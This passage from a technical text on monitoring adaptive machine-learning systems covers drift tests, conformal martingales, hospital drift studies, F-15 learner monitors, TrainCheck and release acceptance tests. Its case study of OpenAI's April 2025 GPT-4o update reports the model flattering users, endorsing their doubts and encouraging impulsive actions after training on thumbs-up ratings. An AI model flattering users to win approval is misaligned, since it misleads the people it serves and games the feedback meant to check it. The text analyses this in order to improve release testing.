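A simple correction divides the significance level among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 percent, each daily test would use a level of 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, expects this to be more cautious than necessary because it ignores how the results depend on each other over time. The correction also requires engineers to fix the number of tests in advance, but software in service has no set end date.

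Heinrichs raises another problem that no correction solves. With enough data, a test can detect a change of any size, including a fall in accuracy from 95 percent to 94.99. Software in heavy use will therefore eventually set off an alarm that is correct but useless. He proposes testing instead whether quality has moved from a baseline by more than a tolerated amount, such as one percentage point. Somebody then has to justify the tolerance, as with any functional invariant.

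### Betting against "no change"

A test martingale lets engineers check the evidence after every item, for as long as they like, without accumulating false alarms. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the data has changed. The gambler bets on conformal p-values, which rank each new item's score among earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and no betting strategy makes money on average.

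Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a simple set of bets. A bet on small p-values, which belong to strange items, multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p:

- p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4.
- p = 0.5 leaves it unchanged.
- p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

The multiplier averages exactly 1 over all values of p, so the game is fair. If the stream changes and the p-values stay around 0.1, wealth passes 100 after 14 items. Another bet increases wealth when p-values are large, because a stream has also changed if its items become unusually typical.

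If engineers raise an alarm when wealth reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. If the chance were 2 percent, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped on reaching 100 would finish with an average of at least 0.02 × 100 = 2. But a fair game cannot double anyone's money on average. In general, a threshold of c limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/c, however long the monitor runs.

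Like conformal calibration, this guarantee assumes that the items are exchangeable while nothing is wrong. Seasonal hospital admissions and consecutive camera frames are not exchangeable, so on such streams the wealth can grow without any change that engineers care about. After each update, engineers also have to recompute any scores taken from the learner, as they do for calibration.

### What the guarantee costs in delay

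The gambler also has to bet before the change, and usually loses wealth by doing so. With the multiplier 1.5 − p, rare lucky runs keep the average wealth at 1, but typical wealth falls by about 4.4 percent per item, to about 0.01 after 100 items without a change. If the p-values then drop to 0.1, wealth takes 28 items to reach 100 instead of 14. After 1,000 items without a change, it takes about 150. Prinster and colleagues limit such losses by spreading the wealth over several bets, one of which is not to bet.

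Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. A monitor that has run for a year before a change may therefore respond far more slowly than a new one. They instead start a new martingale at every item and combine the results, so that one started just before the change has lost almost none of its value. If the starting values add up to no more than 1, the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In their simulation of a sudden shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the restarted version was about 350 times faster than the standard one when the change came latest.

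Giving every gambler a full stake of 1 speeds up detection, but the monitor is then certain to raise a false alarm eventually, and engineers can control only the average run length, which is the mean number of items before that happens. For an average run length of 10,000 and the same shift, the leading term for the delay is ln(10,000)/0.72, or about 13 items, where 0.72 is a measure of how different the two distributions are. Many false alarms could still come early even when the average is high, so Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also show that the chance of a false alarm in the first m items is at most m/10,000.

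These results all assume independent observations and a single abrupt change. Data from a part that wears out slowly violate both assumptions, so the results don't establish how long detection would take.

### Weighted martingales

A standard martingale also raises an alarm for harmless shifts. Prinster and colleagues tested models on medical spending records after a shift in the kind of people the records described. The prediction intervals still covered the true values at least as often as intended. The standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but their weighted version did not.

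The weighted version counts each earlier record according to how common such inputs are now. Suppose 6 of 100 earlier errors are larger than a new one, so p is about 0.06. Five of those six come from patients over 80, who made up 10 percent of the earlier records and now make up 20 percent. Each record from a patient over 80 then counts double and every other record counts slightly less. This raises p to about 0.11, so the error is less surprising once the monitor accounts for the larger share of older patients.

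A second martingale watches the inputs alone. It starts the reweighting when it detects a shift, and the pair together help to identify the cause:

- Only the input martingale rises: the inputs have shifted, but the reweighting copes.
- Both rise: the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting, for instance to patients unlike any in the earlier records.
- Only the weighted one rises: the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

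The last diagnosis is wrong if the input martingale failed to detect a shift. The weighted martingale also needs labels, because its scores are prediction errors.

With the chance of a false alarm limited to 1 percent, the weighted martingale needed an average of 116, 190 and 173 items to detect a changed relation in three datasets. The method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which follows the model's loss directly, needed 537, 603 and 803. The weights reduced needless alarms but did not speed up detection, since the unweighted martingale was about as fast. None of the models learned during these tests.

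Prinster and colleagues found that their original theorem was false and added a condition that matters for models that learn. Given which items have arrived so far, the next item must not depend on the order in which they arrived. They say that this condition holds in their experiments. It may fail for adaptive software, because the order of the training data can affect what the model learns, and the model's behaviour can affect which data arrive next.

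### A reference that moves with the data

Updating the reference data as the software adapts keeps the monitor from raising alarms over changes the learner has already absorbed, but it can also hide slow drift completely. Suppose the mean of an input rises by 0.1 standard deviations a week and the reference is the previous four weeks. Those weeks are on average 2.5 weeks old, so the current week always differs from the reference by 0.25 standard deviations. After 30 weeks the mean has risen by 3 standard deviations, but the measured difference is still 0.25.

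Whether a shift of 0.25 triggers an alarm depends on the sample size. With 20 items a week, the shift equals one standard error and can't be distinguished from chance. With 500 items a week, it equals five standard errors, so the test will flag it, but it will report the same small shift every week, and a tolerance of 0.3 would suppress the alarm every time. If each week is compared with a fixed reference instead, the difference exceeds 0.3 in the fourth week.

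A reference window that moves with the data also absorbs sudden changes. If the mean jumps by 1, the difference between each new week and the previous four weeks is 1 in the first week, then 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and zero. A monitor that misses the jump during those four weeks will never detect it. An adaptive window has the same weakness once it has dropped its older data, and so does a conformal martingale that adds every new item to the pool it ranks against. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas note that observations from before the change become a negligible fraction of the sample as such a stream continues.

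A fixed reference also has drawbacks. A hospital that compares January with a reference from July will get an alarm every winter, so the reference should cover a full year and let engineers compare each season with the same season. After a lasting, legitimate change, the alarm stays on until somebody deals with it. This is annoying, but it forces a person to decide whether the new conditions are acceptable. With a moving reference, the new conditions become the baseline after four weeks, whether or not anyone has reviewed them.

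Engineers should therefore run both comparisons, using the moving reference to find sudden changes and the fixed one to measure the total distance from the conditions they approved. They should keep the following fixed:

- the reference data from the time of release, with dates
- the network that reduces each item to a few numbers, because otherwise its updates will look like drift
- a copy of the released model
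- a set of stored inputs with known correct answers
- the tolerance, measured from release and not from last month

A frozen copy of the learner and a set of stored inputs help separate two causes of changed outputs. The data have drifted if the frozen copy's outputs change on new data, and the learner has changed if the current version's outputs change on the stored inputs. A monitor that tracks only the current learner's outputs on current data cannot distinguish these causes, and it may report no change if the two effects cancel out.

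When engineers accept new conditions as normal, they should add a new dated reference and keep the old one, so that many small approvals cannot add up to a large change unnoticed.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have produced some of the best evidence on drift, because they keep long records and the COVID-19 pandemic changed their patients abruptly. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They used a classifier for 14 findings that did not learn while in service. To test for drift, they applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to a frozen autoencoder's summary of each image, to the classifier's outputs, and to both together.

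The pandemic experiment compared samples of 500 images from two 30-day periods, 30 days apart, and moved both periods forward together. The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. The second alarm is typical of a moving reference, since a return to normal is also a change from the recent past. The classifier's average AUROC (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) hardly changed during this time.

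In other trials, they replaced part of a sample with one kind of patient. The combined detector detected the change when 5 percent of the sample was replaced with extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30 percent for patients over 65, a difference they could not explain. When they added men, samples of 500 never gave a p-value below 0.1, even with half the sample replaced. With samples of 4,000, the p-value fell below 0.05 only when 40 percent were extra men. A small hospital might need months to collect that many images. The p-values are also not corrected for repeated testing, so an isolated value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

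Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used drift alarms to trigger retraining. Their data covered 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and the model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs, so they needed no labels to detect drift.

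The detector found shifts between age groups, between sources of admission and after changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests, but none between the sexes or after an upgrade to a heart test. Detection during the pandemic depended on the time window. Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier data showed no shift, but a 14-day rolling window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

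They then replayed records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, updating the model when the detector raised an alarm. The model is adaptive software that learns in batches, though it was tested on past records rather than live patients. Updating on alarms worked better than updating at fixed intervals, and reportedly raised AUROC during the pandemic by 0.44 compared with a locked model.

That figure needs caution, because even if the updated model had been perfect, the locked one would have scored at most 0.56. That is little better than guessing, yet the same paper reports scores between 0.75 and 0.87 for the original model on the main groups of diagnoses. Subasri and colleagues also tuned the alarm level, the sample size and the amount of training data, apparently on the period they report, which tends to make a method look better than it is. At their chosen alarm level of 0.01, about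 550 daily tests would produce five or six false alarms on average, and each could trigger an unnecessary update. Retraining, unlike detection, needed labels, so the best version used the previous 60 days of data to allow for late labels. Training for longer made the model forget what it had learned before.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) asked whether shifts in the data alone could serve as a warning of changes in performance. They trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 on the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital, then tested each model on every other year without further training. Both the data and the models' scores fell into two groups of years, before and after the hospital changed its system of diagnosis codes, and the groupings matched more closely than expected by chance.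 The study has only 12 yearly points, some admissions may carry the wrong year, and one event dominates the result. It shows that a large change in record-keeping affected both the data and the models, but not that smaller shifts give useful warning.

### A shift is not yet harm

In Kore and colleagues' data, the detector found a shift while average performance stayed level, but the shift may still have been harmful. The average covered 14 findings, and scores for individual findings moved more than the average did. A program had also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have altered the labels. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* reports both a shift and lower performance. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave p below 0.001 when X-rays came from another manufacturer's machine, and the model's AUC was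 lower on every outside test set.

Labels can also be misleading when the sample is out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a triage program every month on 90 men and 10 women, because that was once the mix of patients. Suppose 8 percent of alerts are wrong for men and 20 percent for women. The monthly check then gives an overall error rate of 9.2 percent. If the real mix reverses, the true rate rises to 18.8 percent, but the check still gives 9.2. An input monitor would detect the change in the mix of patients, and the hospital could then update its sample.

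A drift alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but it should not be the only one. Ginart and colleagues compared three policies on eight data streams, using models that did not learn during the tests. Under one policy, experts labelled data on a fixed schedule, and under another, only when the inputs seemed to drift. The second usually did better but in some cases did much worse, because it kept using an old estimate of the model's accuracy when the detector raised no alarm. The third policy, their own, collects labels more often when the inputs look unusual but never stops collecting them entirely. It gave the best balance between labelling cost and the accuracy of the estimate.

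*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a second model to get more out of a small number of true labels. The second model labels many items, and a small set with true labels corrects its bias. Suppose the monitored model appears to be wrong on 8 percent of 1,000 items labelled by the second model. On 100 items with true labels, it is wrong on 12 percent, but the second model's labels would have put that at 9 percent. The corrected estimate is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 percent. The monitor raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error since release exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a tolerated amount. The method limits false alarms however bad the second model is, provided the items with true labels are a random sample of the current stream. This guarantee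 fails if, for example, doctors label only the cases that puzzle them.

Because the monitor averages errors over the whole time since release, a long good record delays the alarm. Suppose a model has had a 5 percent error rate for 100 weeks, the tolerated increase is 2 percentage points, and the error rate jumps to 15 percent. The average passes 7 percent only after 25 more weeks, even if every label is known. Engineers can restart the average at intervals, but each restart is another test with its own chance of a false alarm. The method was also designed for a fixed model, and a model that adapts in use needs a different risk monitor.

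A measured rise in loss is a better trigger for resource-intensive action than a shift in the inputs. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a monitor of this general kind, the expected detection delay shrinks as the rise in loss grows, so the worst failures are detected soonest. A test on inputs lacks this property, because a large shift in an irrelevant measurement triggers it faster than a small shift in a vital one.

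Engineers who confirm a loss of accuracy still have to decide whether to retrain. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as an option after they have found the cause. If a scanner is miscalibrated, a model retrained on its images will adapt to the fault, and the model's errors will return when a technician repairs the scanner.

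## Watching the learner itself

A learner can go wrong even when its data are correct and the stream has not drifted. The learner described earlier keeps a single estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new reading. If someone sets the step to 2.1 times the gap instead, the estimate overshoots, and each update leaves it on the other side of the correct value, with an error 10 percent larger. An estimate that starts 0.1 too high is off by 0.67 after 20 updates.

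Real learners can fail in less obvious ways, even when every individual reading is correct. Liu and colleagues note that neural networks had difficulty in experiments when data arrived at varying rates, were too uniform or contained sudden jumps.

A learner's predictions can also change the data it trains on next. Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2023), in *Online ML Self-adaptation in Face of Traps*, simulated drones that scare birds away from crops and share a charger with too few slots. A neural network, retrained after each round, predicted how long a drone would wait for a slot. When it predicted short waits, the drones arrived with low batteries, charging took longer and the queue grew. The network then learned to predict long waits, so in the next round the drones came early, charged quickly and produced data with short waits. Each round's data were accurate but did not reflect waits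 in the next round. Training on several rounds together prevented the oscillation.

### A number that should fall

Control engineers have a standard way to show that a system settles. They define a Lyapunov function V, which turns the system's whole state x into one number that acts as a distance from the settled solution. If that solution is at x = 0, V has to meet three conditions in some region around it:

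1. V(0) = 0.
2. V(x) > 0 for every other state in the region.
3. V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ 0 at every step.

The third is the decrease condition. When all three hold, the system is stable, meaning that any state starting near the solution stays near it. If V falls strictly at every step, the state also approaches the solution, which engineers call asymptotic stability. If the state approaches the solution from every possible starting point, the stability is global.

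For the one-number learner, let x be the error in the estimate and V = x². A step size of 0.1 turns x into 0.9x, so V shrinks to 81 percent of its value at each update. A step size of 2.1 turns x into −1.1x, so V grows by 21 percent and violates the decrease condition at the first update.

This calculation requires the true value, which nobody knows in flight, so a monitor has to use something it can measure, such as the squared gap between the estimate and the latest reading. That substitute behaves much like V when readings are accurate, but it also jumps when a reading is wrong.

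### Four monitors inside the F-15's learner

The F-15's online network is a dynamic cell structure, a set of linked cells that spread out to match the shape of the data. Kohonen's rule moves the cells closest to a new data point towards it, and the competitive Hebbian rule links cells that respond to the same point. If learning goes well, distances between cells come to resemble distances in the data.

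Liu and colleagues compare the two sets of distances to measure how well the network fits. Their four measures cover different aspects of the two rules and differ in how strongly they react to each kind of failure. An engineer can then follow four graphs instead of one for each of the data's several dozen dimensions.

They tested the monitors on the same two simulated failures as the novelty detector. In both runs, the monitors' values spiked after the failure at frame 100, with no prominent spikes before it. After the left stabilator stuck, the values returned to near zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds. After the right aileron lost half its surface, recovery took longer, which fits the more severe damage.

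The novelty detector had already responded to both failures, so the spikes add little as an alarm. The recovery is more useful, because only a monitor on the learner can show when the network has adapted to the damage. A novelty detector with a fixed boundary may go on rating data from the damaged aircraft as novel for the rest of the flight. As with the novelty detector, the evidence is limited to graphs from one run of each failure.

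### What a spike means

A spike shows that the network is adapting intensely because it does not yet fit its data. Liu and colleagues conclude that confidence in its output falls drastically during this time. Whether this endangers the aircraft depends on factors such as its height and how much the controller relies on that output. For example, 2.5 seconds of poor corrections may be harmless during a gentle cruise but dangerous close to the ground.

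Low values can also mislead, because they mean only that the learner fits its data. A suddenly broken sensor and real damage both make the monitor spike and then settle. A slow fault may not cause a spike. Suppose the readings for the one-number learner rise by 0.001 per update, at 20 updates a second. The estimate stays within 0.01 of the readings, so the squared gap never exceeds 0.0001, but after 50 seconds the estimate has risen from 1 to about 2. Only a functional invariant or a comparison with fixed reference data would detect this.

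The F-15's monitors are called "Lyapunov-like" because they do not prove stability. A proof establishes the decrease condition for every path through a region before the system takes any of them. The monitors compute values only along the path the network actually takes, and a falling value does not guarantee that the next one will be lower. The values also rise when something on the aircraft breaks, because the network then has to find a different solution. In *Stability Monitoring and Analysis of Learning in Adaptive Systems*, Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006) therefore call stability a "heuristic measure of reliability".

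They also combine the monitors' outputs into one degree of belief that learning is stable, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for weighing evidence from several sources. One number is easier for a pilot to read than four graphs, but it can hide a reading that differs from the other three. That reading may be correct, because the four monitors react differently to different failures.

A forecast of the recovery time would make spikes easier to interpret. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, derived a method for predicting, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network will need to become stable again. For the one-number learner with a step of a tenth, a jump of 0.4 in the true value raises V to 0.16. Falling to a hundredth of that takes ln(100) / −ln(0.81), or about 22 updates, which last 1.1 seconds. The monitor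 can use this forecast to set a deadline. If V is still high after three seconds, the learner is not recovering as expected.

### How far to trust one output

A network can have settled overall and still be unreliable for the aircraft's current flight condition. The West Virginia group therefore attached a validity index to each output of the F-15's network. The software computes how trustworthy a given output is from statistics it collects while the network adapts. In the group's experiments with the F-15 system, the index was effective at indicating poor fit where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

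A simplified index shows the principle. Divide the flight conditions into regions, and for each one record the number of examples n and the standard deviation s of the network's errors. The uncertainty of the average correction there is about s/√n:

- Cruise: 100 examples with s = 0.02 give 0.02/10 = 0.002.
- Steep climb: 4 examples with s = 0.05 give 0.05/2 = 0.025.

The network may output the same correction in both regions, but the correction for the steep climb is more than ten times as uncertain. A controller could give such a correction less weight or use only the baseline value.

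However, these statistics describe the past. Just after the tail breaks, the cruise region still has its 100 good examples, so this index would still look good until new errors accumulate. It would also look good for a faulty sensor whose readings are consistent.

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* uses Lyapunov functions where the network learns from each frame and the validity index where it learns from a buffer, probably because the network's output reaches the controller at a different stage of learning in each mode. A network that learns from each frame supplies corrections while it is still changing, so engineers need to know whether it is converging. A network that learns from a buffer can go over the same stored points many times, and it will usually end up fitting them well whatever they contain. The one-number learner, for example, removes more than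 99.99 percent of its error in 100 passes over the same reading. A convergence monitor would show almost nothing unusual. Engineers would still need to know whether the buffer contained enough good data near the present flight condition, which is closer to what the validity index measures.

A learner that predicts accurately may still not help the system much. In the drone simulation, Töpfer and colleagues found that always predicting a wait of about 35 time steps protected the field and the drones about as well as the trained network did. They attribute this to a weak relation between prediction errors and the whole system's performance. A monitor on the learner therefore needs to run alongside one on the system's behaviour.

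### Rules for a sound training run

A fault in the training software can spoil learning too. In 2022, Hugging Face trained the language model BLOOM-176B on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Each GPU kept a full copy of some small layers, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. A bug applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, to only one of the copies, so they diverged. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and nobody noticed the bug for 10 days.

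Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, studied 88 silent errors of this kind. About a third came from users' own code and another third from the frameworks that training programs build on. Most of the rest came from faulty mathematical operations, hardware or compilers. The team then built TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules from sound training runs and checks them in later ones. It works in four steps:

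1. Run training programs with no known faults, and record their function calls and changes to the model.
2. Generate candidate rules from five templates, such as "these two values always match" or "this function call always changes the model's parameters".
3. Look for a condition that separates the cases where a rule holds from those where it fails. Discard the rule if there is none.
4. Check the remaining rules continuously while a new run trains.

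Step 3 distinguishes TrainCheck from tools that keep the rules that hold most often. For BLOOM, the important rule was that parameters on different GPUs must match. In the sample run, this rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split among the GPUs, so their parameters are supposed to differ. The rule always held once TrainCheck restricted it to layers that are not split. TrainCheck learned the restricted rule from a run on only two GPUs.

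Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors they had reproduced. It detected 18, each within one training iteration after the fault took effect. It missed one program that miscalculated its number of training steps and stopped early, and another that saved the model incorrectly. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and the size of gradients together caught only two of the errors, both in models that had stopped learning completely. An existing method that checks the shapes of data arrays caught one.

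The result is probably somewhat favourable to TrainCheck, since Jiang and colleagues chose its templates after studying similar errors, but 14 of the 20 errors came from outside that study. *TTrace* (2025) also supports the comparison with loss monitors, with an example in which a faulty training program's loss and gradient curves stayed close to a correct program's for many steps.

TrainCheck raises fewer false alarms when the sample runs closely resemble the new one. Across 63 tutorial programs with no known bugs, the false-positive rate stayed below 2 percent when TrainCheck had learned from five or six programs of the same type, and below 5 percent with two or three. In one investigation of a real fault, the sample run used a very different kind of network, and 48 of the 100 reported violations were irrelevant. The engineers could still find the cause because the other 52 all pointed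 to an optimiser that was not connected to the model's parameters. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2 percent.

None of the models in these tests learned in service, but a company that retrains in batches runs such a program for every update. The rules cover only the mechanics of training. TrainCheck deliberately does not check for badly chosen settings, so it would not flag the step size of 2.1. Its rules would also not catch a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

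### Bounding the error of a model that adapts in use

Test-time adaptation is closer to the F-15's situation. The model updates itself in service on each batch of inputs, without labels. One common method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. This often helps with blurred or noisy images, but the model can also raise its confidence by putting every image in the same class. Researchers call this collapse, and it often happens without visible warning.

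Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extended a sequential monitor to such models. It follows the average error of all the versions so far, each measured on the batch it handled:

average error = (error of version 1 + … + error of version t) / t

An alarm requires this average to exceed the original model's error by more than a tolerated amount, after allowing for chance. The drift monitor that combines true labels with a second model's labels has the same requirement.

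With labels for items from the stream, the calculation is direct and works for any way of updating the model. But test-time adaptation exists because labels are missing, so Schirmer and colleagues also derived a version that needs only labelled examples from the original conditions. They used 1,000. This version flags an item as doubtful when the model's confidence in its top class is low. For a simple count of right and wrong answers, the bound is:

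error rate in service ≥ share of items flagged now − share that were flagged but correct in the original data

If the model now flags 30 percent of items, and 4 percent of the original examples were flagged but correct, at least 26 percent of current answers are wrong, before allowing for chance.

This assumes that the share of flagged but correct answers exceeds the original 4 percent by no more than the share of wrong answers that the flags miss. If fog makes a model less confident without making it wrong, so that 20 of the 30 percent flagged are correct and the flags miss no errors, the true error rate is 10 percent, not 26. Nobody can check the assumption in service without labels. Schirmer and colleagues had labels in their tests and found that the assumption nearly always held for adapting models after the first few batches.

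Confidence also changes as the model adapts. TENT raises it by design, so a fixed cut-off for "low confidence" would soon flag almost nothing. The monitor therefore runs each new version on the 1,000 stored examples and chooses the cut-off that best separates that version's right answers from its wrong ones.

In tests with four adaptation methods, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when the images contained strong noise. It raised no alarm on unaltered images, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerated 5 percentage points. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues made a model collapse by setting its learning rate far too high, and the monitor detected this soon after the model began to put every image in one class. The stored examples probably explain why the monitor still worked when the model's confidence had become meaningless. A collapsed model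 gets most of these examples wrong, so the new cut-off flags nearly everything.

The monitor failed for methods that adapt only a model's last layer, because their confidence scores varied too little from one image to the next. Replacing confidence with the distance to the nearest class centre gave a tighter bound. Engineers therefore have to test the monitor with the learner they use. The tests also allowed up to a 20 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, which may be too high for a system where each alarm takes equipment out of service. The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a model that becomes confidently wrong on new inputs while still handling the stored examples well could go undetected.

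This design compares every version with the original model rather than the previous one, so it measures the full extent of a gradual decline. However, the running average delays the alarm after a long period of good performance.

### Accepting or rejecting an update

A company that retrains in batches can stop a bad version before anyone uses it by requiring each new version to pass an acceptance test before it replaces the current one. Unlike trial training, which checks candidate data, an acceptance test checks the finished version, including any changes to its code, settings or rewards. The new version should satisfy every functional invariant, do well on held-out cases, and compare well with the previous version item by item.

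If engineers compare each update only with the previous version, accuracy can decline slowly without being noticed. In the paired comparison described earlier, the standard error on 1,000 held-out cases was about 0.4 percentage points. If engineers reject an update when accuracy drops by more than 0.66 points, they will reject about 5 percent of harmless updates. But an update that truly lowers accuracy by 0.3 points will pass about four times in five. After 20 such updates, accuracy is 6 points lower, even though each test result looked like ordinary variation.

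Comparing the current version with the released one would make the loss obvious. Two versions so far apart might differ on 100 of the 1,000 cases, which gives a standard error of about 1 point, so a drop of 6 points would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers should set a limit on the total decline since release as well as on the decline per update. Cursor's coding model is updated as often as every five hours, and at that rate 20 updates take about four days.

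An average can also rise while part of the system's work gets worse. An update might gain 2 points of accuracy on 90 percent of cases and lose 10 points on the rest. Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points, so the update passes. Three such updates raise overall accuracy by 2.4 points but lower accuracy on the smaller group by 30. Each group of cases that matters therefore needs its own limit on how far accuracy can fall.

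Held-out cases also become less useful as engineers reuse them. If engineers train ten equally good candidates and random variation in each score is about 0.4 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 0.6 points better than average. Choosing it gives them a version that happens to suit those 1,000 cases. They can limit the effect by replacing some cases regularly and keeping a separate set for occasional checks.

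### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, within days of release because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o did not learn while it answered, but it was still adaptive software because OpenAI retrained it in batches, partly on users' reactions. OpenAI describes the incident in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

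The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. Together, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, while users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

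To see how harmless changes can combine in this way, suppose the main reward is 0.4 higher for an honest answer than for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.3 higher for the flattering one.

- One change gives users' ratings 45 percent of the weight. The honest answer still leads by 0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.085.
- Another change halves the main reward's preference for honesty. On its own, it leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.2.
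- With both changes, the result is 0.55 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 0.3 = −0.025, so training now favours flattery.

Testing each change separately would not have revealed this. OpenAI did test the combined model before release:

| Check | Result | What it did not measure |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Whether agreeable answers served them well |
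| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | Sycophancy as an explicit item to check |

The trial with users was not independent evidence that the update was good, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that training had just taught the model to raise. A model that learns to win approval will tend to pass a test that counts approval. The ratings also captured immediate reactions. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions change over time.

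OpenAI's safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test tracked sycophancy, even though the company had a written requirement against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour had an entire section on it.

That left the expert testers as the only warning. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good evaluations and the positive response from users, and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

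A simple acceptance test could have checked for the missing property by submitting the same business plan twice, once from a user who is excited about it and once from a user who doubts it, and counting how often the model's verdict matched the user's attitude both times. If this happened in 10 of 100 pairs with the previous version and in 30 with the new one, the update should not pass, however much users liked it. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also said its evaluations would not catch everything, and that it planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

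## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alarms

OpenAI could respond to its alarm by restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, because what users needed had not changed in the meantime. But restoring an earlier version of the learner would not help an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail, because every saved version describes the undamaged aircraft. The learner has to adapt, using data that a novelty detector will flag and a strict filter would block.

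Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives an idea of what would be lost by blocking. The flights used a second-generation learner, which adds corrections directly to the control commands instead of estimating derivatives. Engineers deliberately made the F-15 less stable by changing how its canards (small surfaces ahead of the wing) responded to the angle of attack. With the learner off, the gain of the pitch control loop could have fallen by 46 percent after a mild change before the aircraft became unstable, but by only 18 percent after a severe one. Turning the learner on improved this margin, but its corrections kept changing as long as the pilot was manoeuvring.

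### Matching the response to the alarm

Engineers need separate rules for what the learner may train on after an alarm and how far the system may act on the learner's output. If the aircraft is damaged, the learner should train on the new data, but the controller may have to limit the learner's output until it settles. If a sensor glitches briefly, the learner should skip the data, and its output is probably still usable because it is based on earlier readings.

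| Response | When it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | The input is unfamiliar, but every functional invariant holds | Somebody's time; it gives no protection |
| Discard the item | The disturbance is brief or the record is corrupt | A possibly useful example |
| Pause learning | The data are doubtful, but the learner still works | The learner stops following real changes |
| Restore an earlier version | Recent updates did harm, and outside conditions are as before | Everything learned correctly since then |
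| Switch to the fallback | The learner's output could soon do harm | All adaptation, and perhaps a jolt |
| Hand over to a person | There is time, and the person can do more than the fallback | Delay, and errors by someone out of practice |

The F-15 flights provide some evidence on the last response. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports two test pilots' ratings of the aircraft with one stabilator frozen and the learner off. On the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10, one pilot rated large corrections 6 on his first attempt and 3 on a later flight with the same failure. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, apparently by moving the stick diagonally without noticing. His improvement favours handing over to a person, but a pilot in service would normally be meeting the failure for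 the first time.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability of danger, M the harm that a response would prevent, and F the cost of responding when nothing is wrong. Responding is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected waste:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which gives p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should respond once the probability of a real problem reaches 1/101, or about 1 percent. Responses to cases right at that threshold will be wrong about 99 times in 100.

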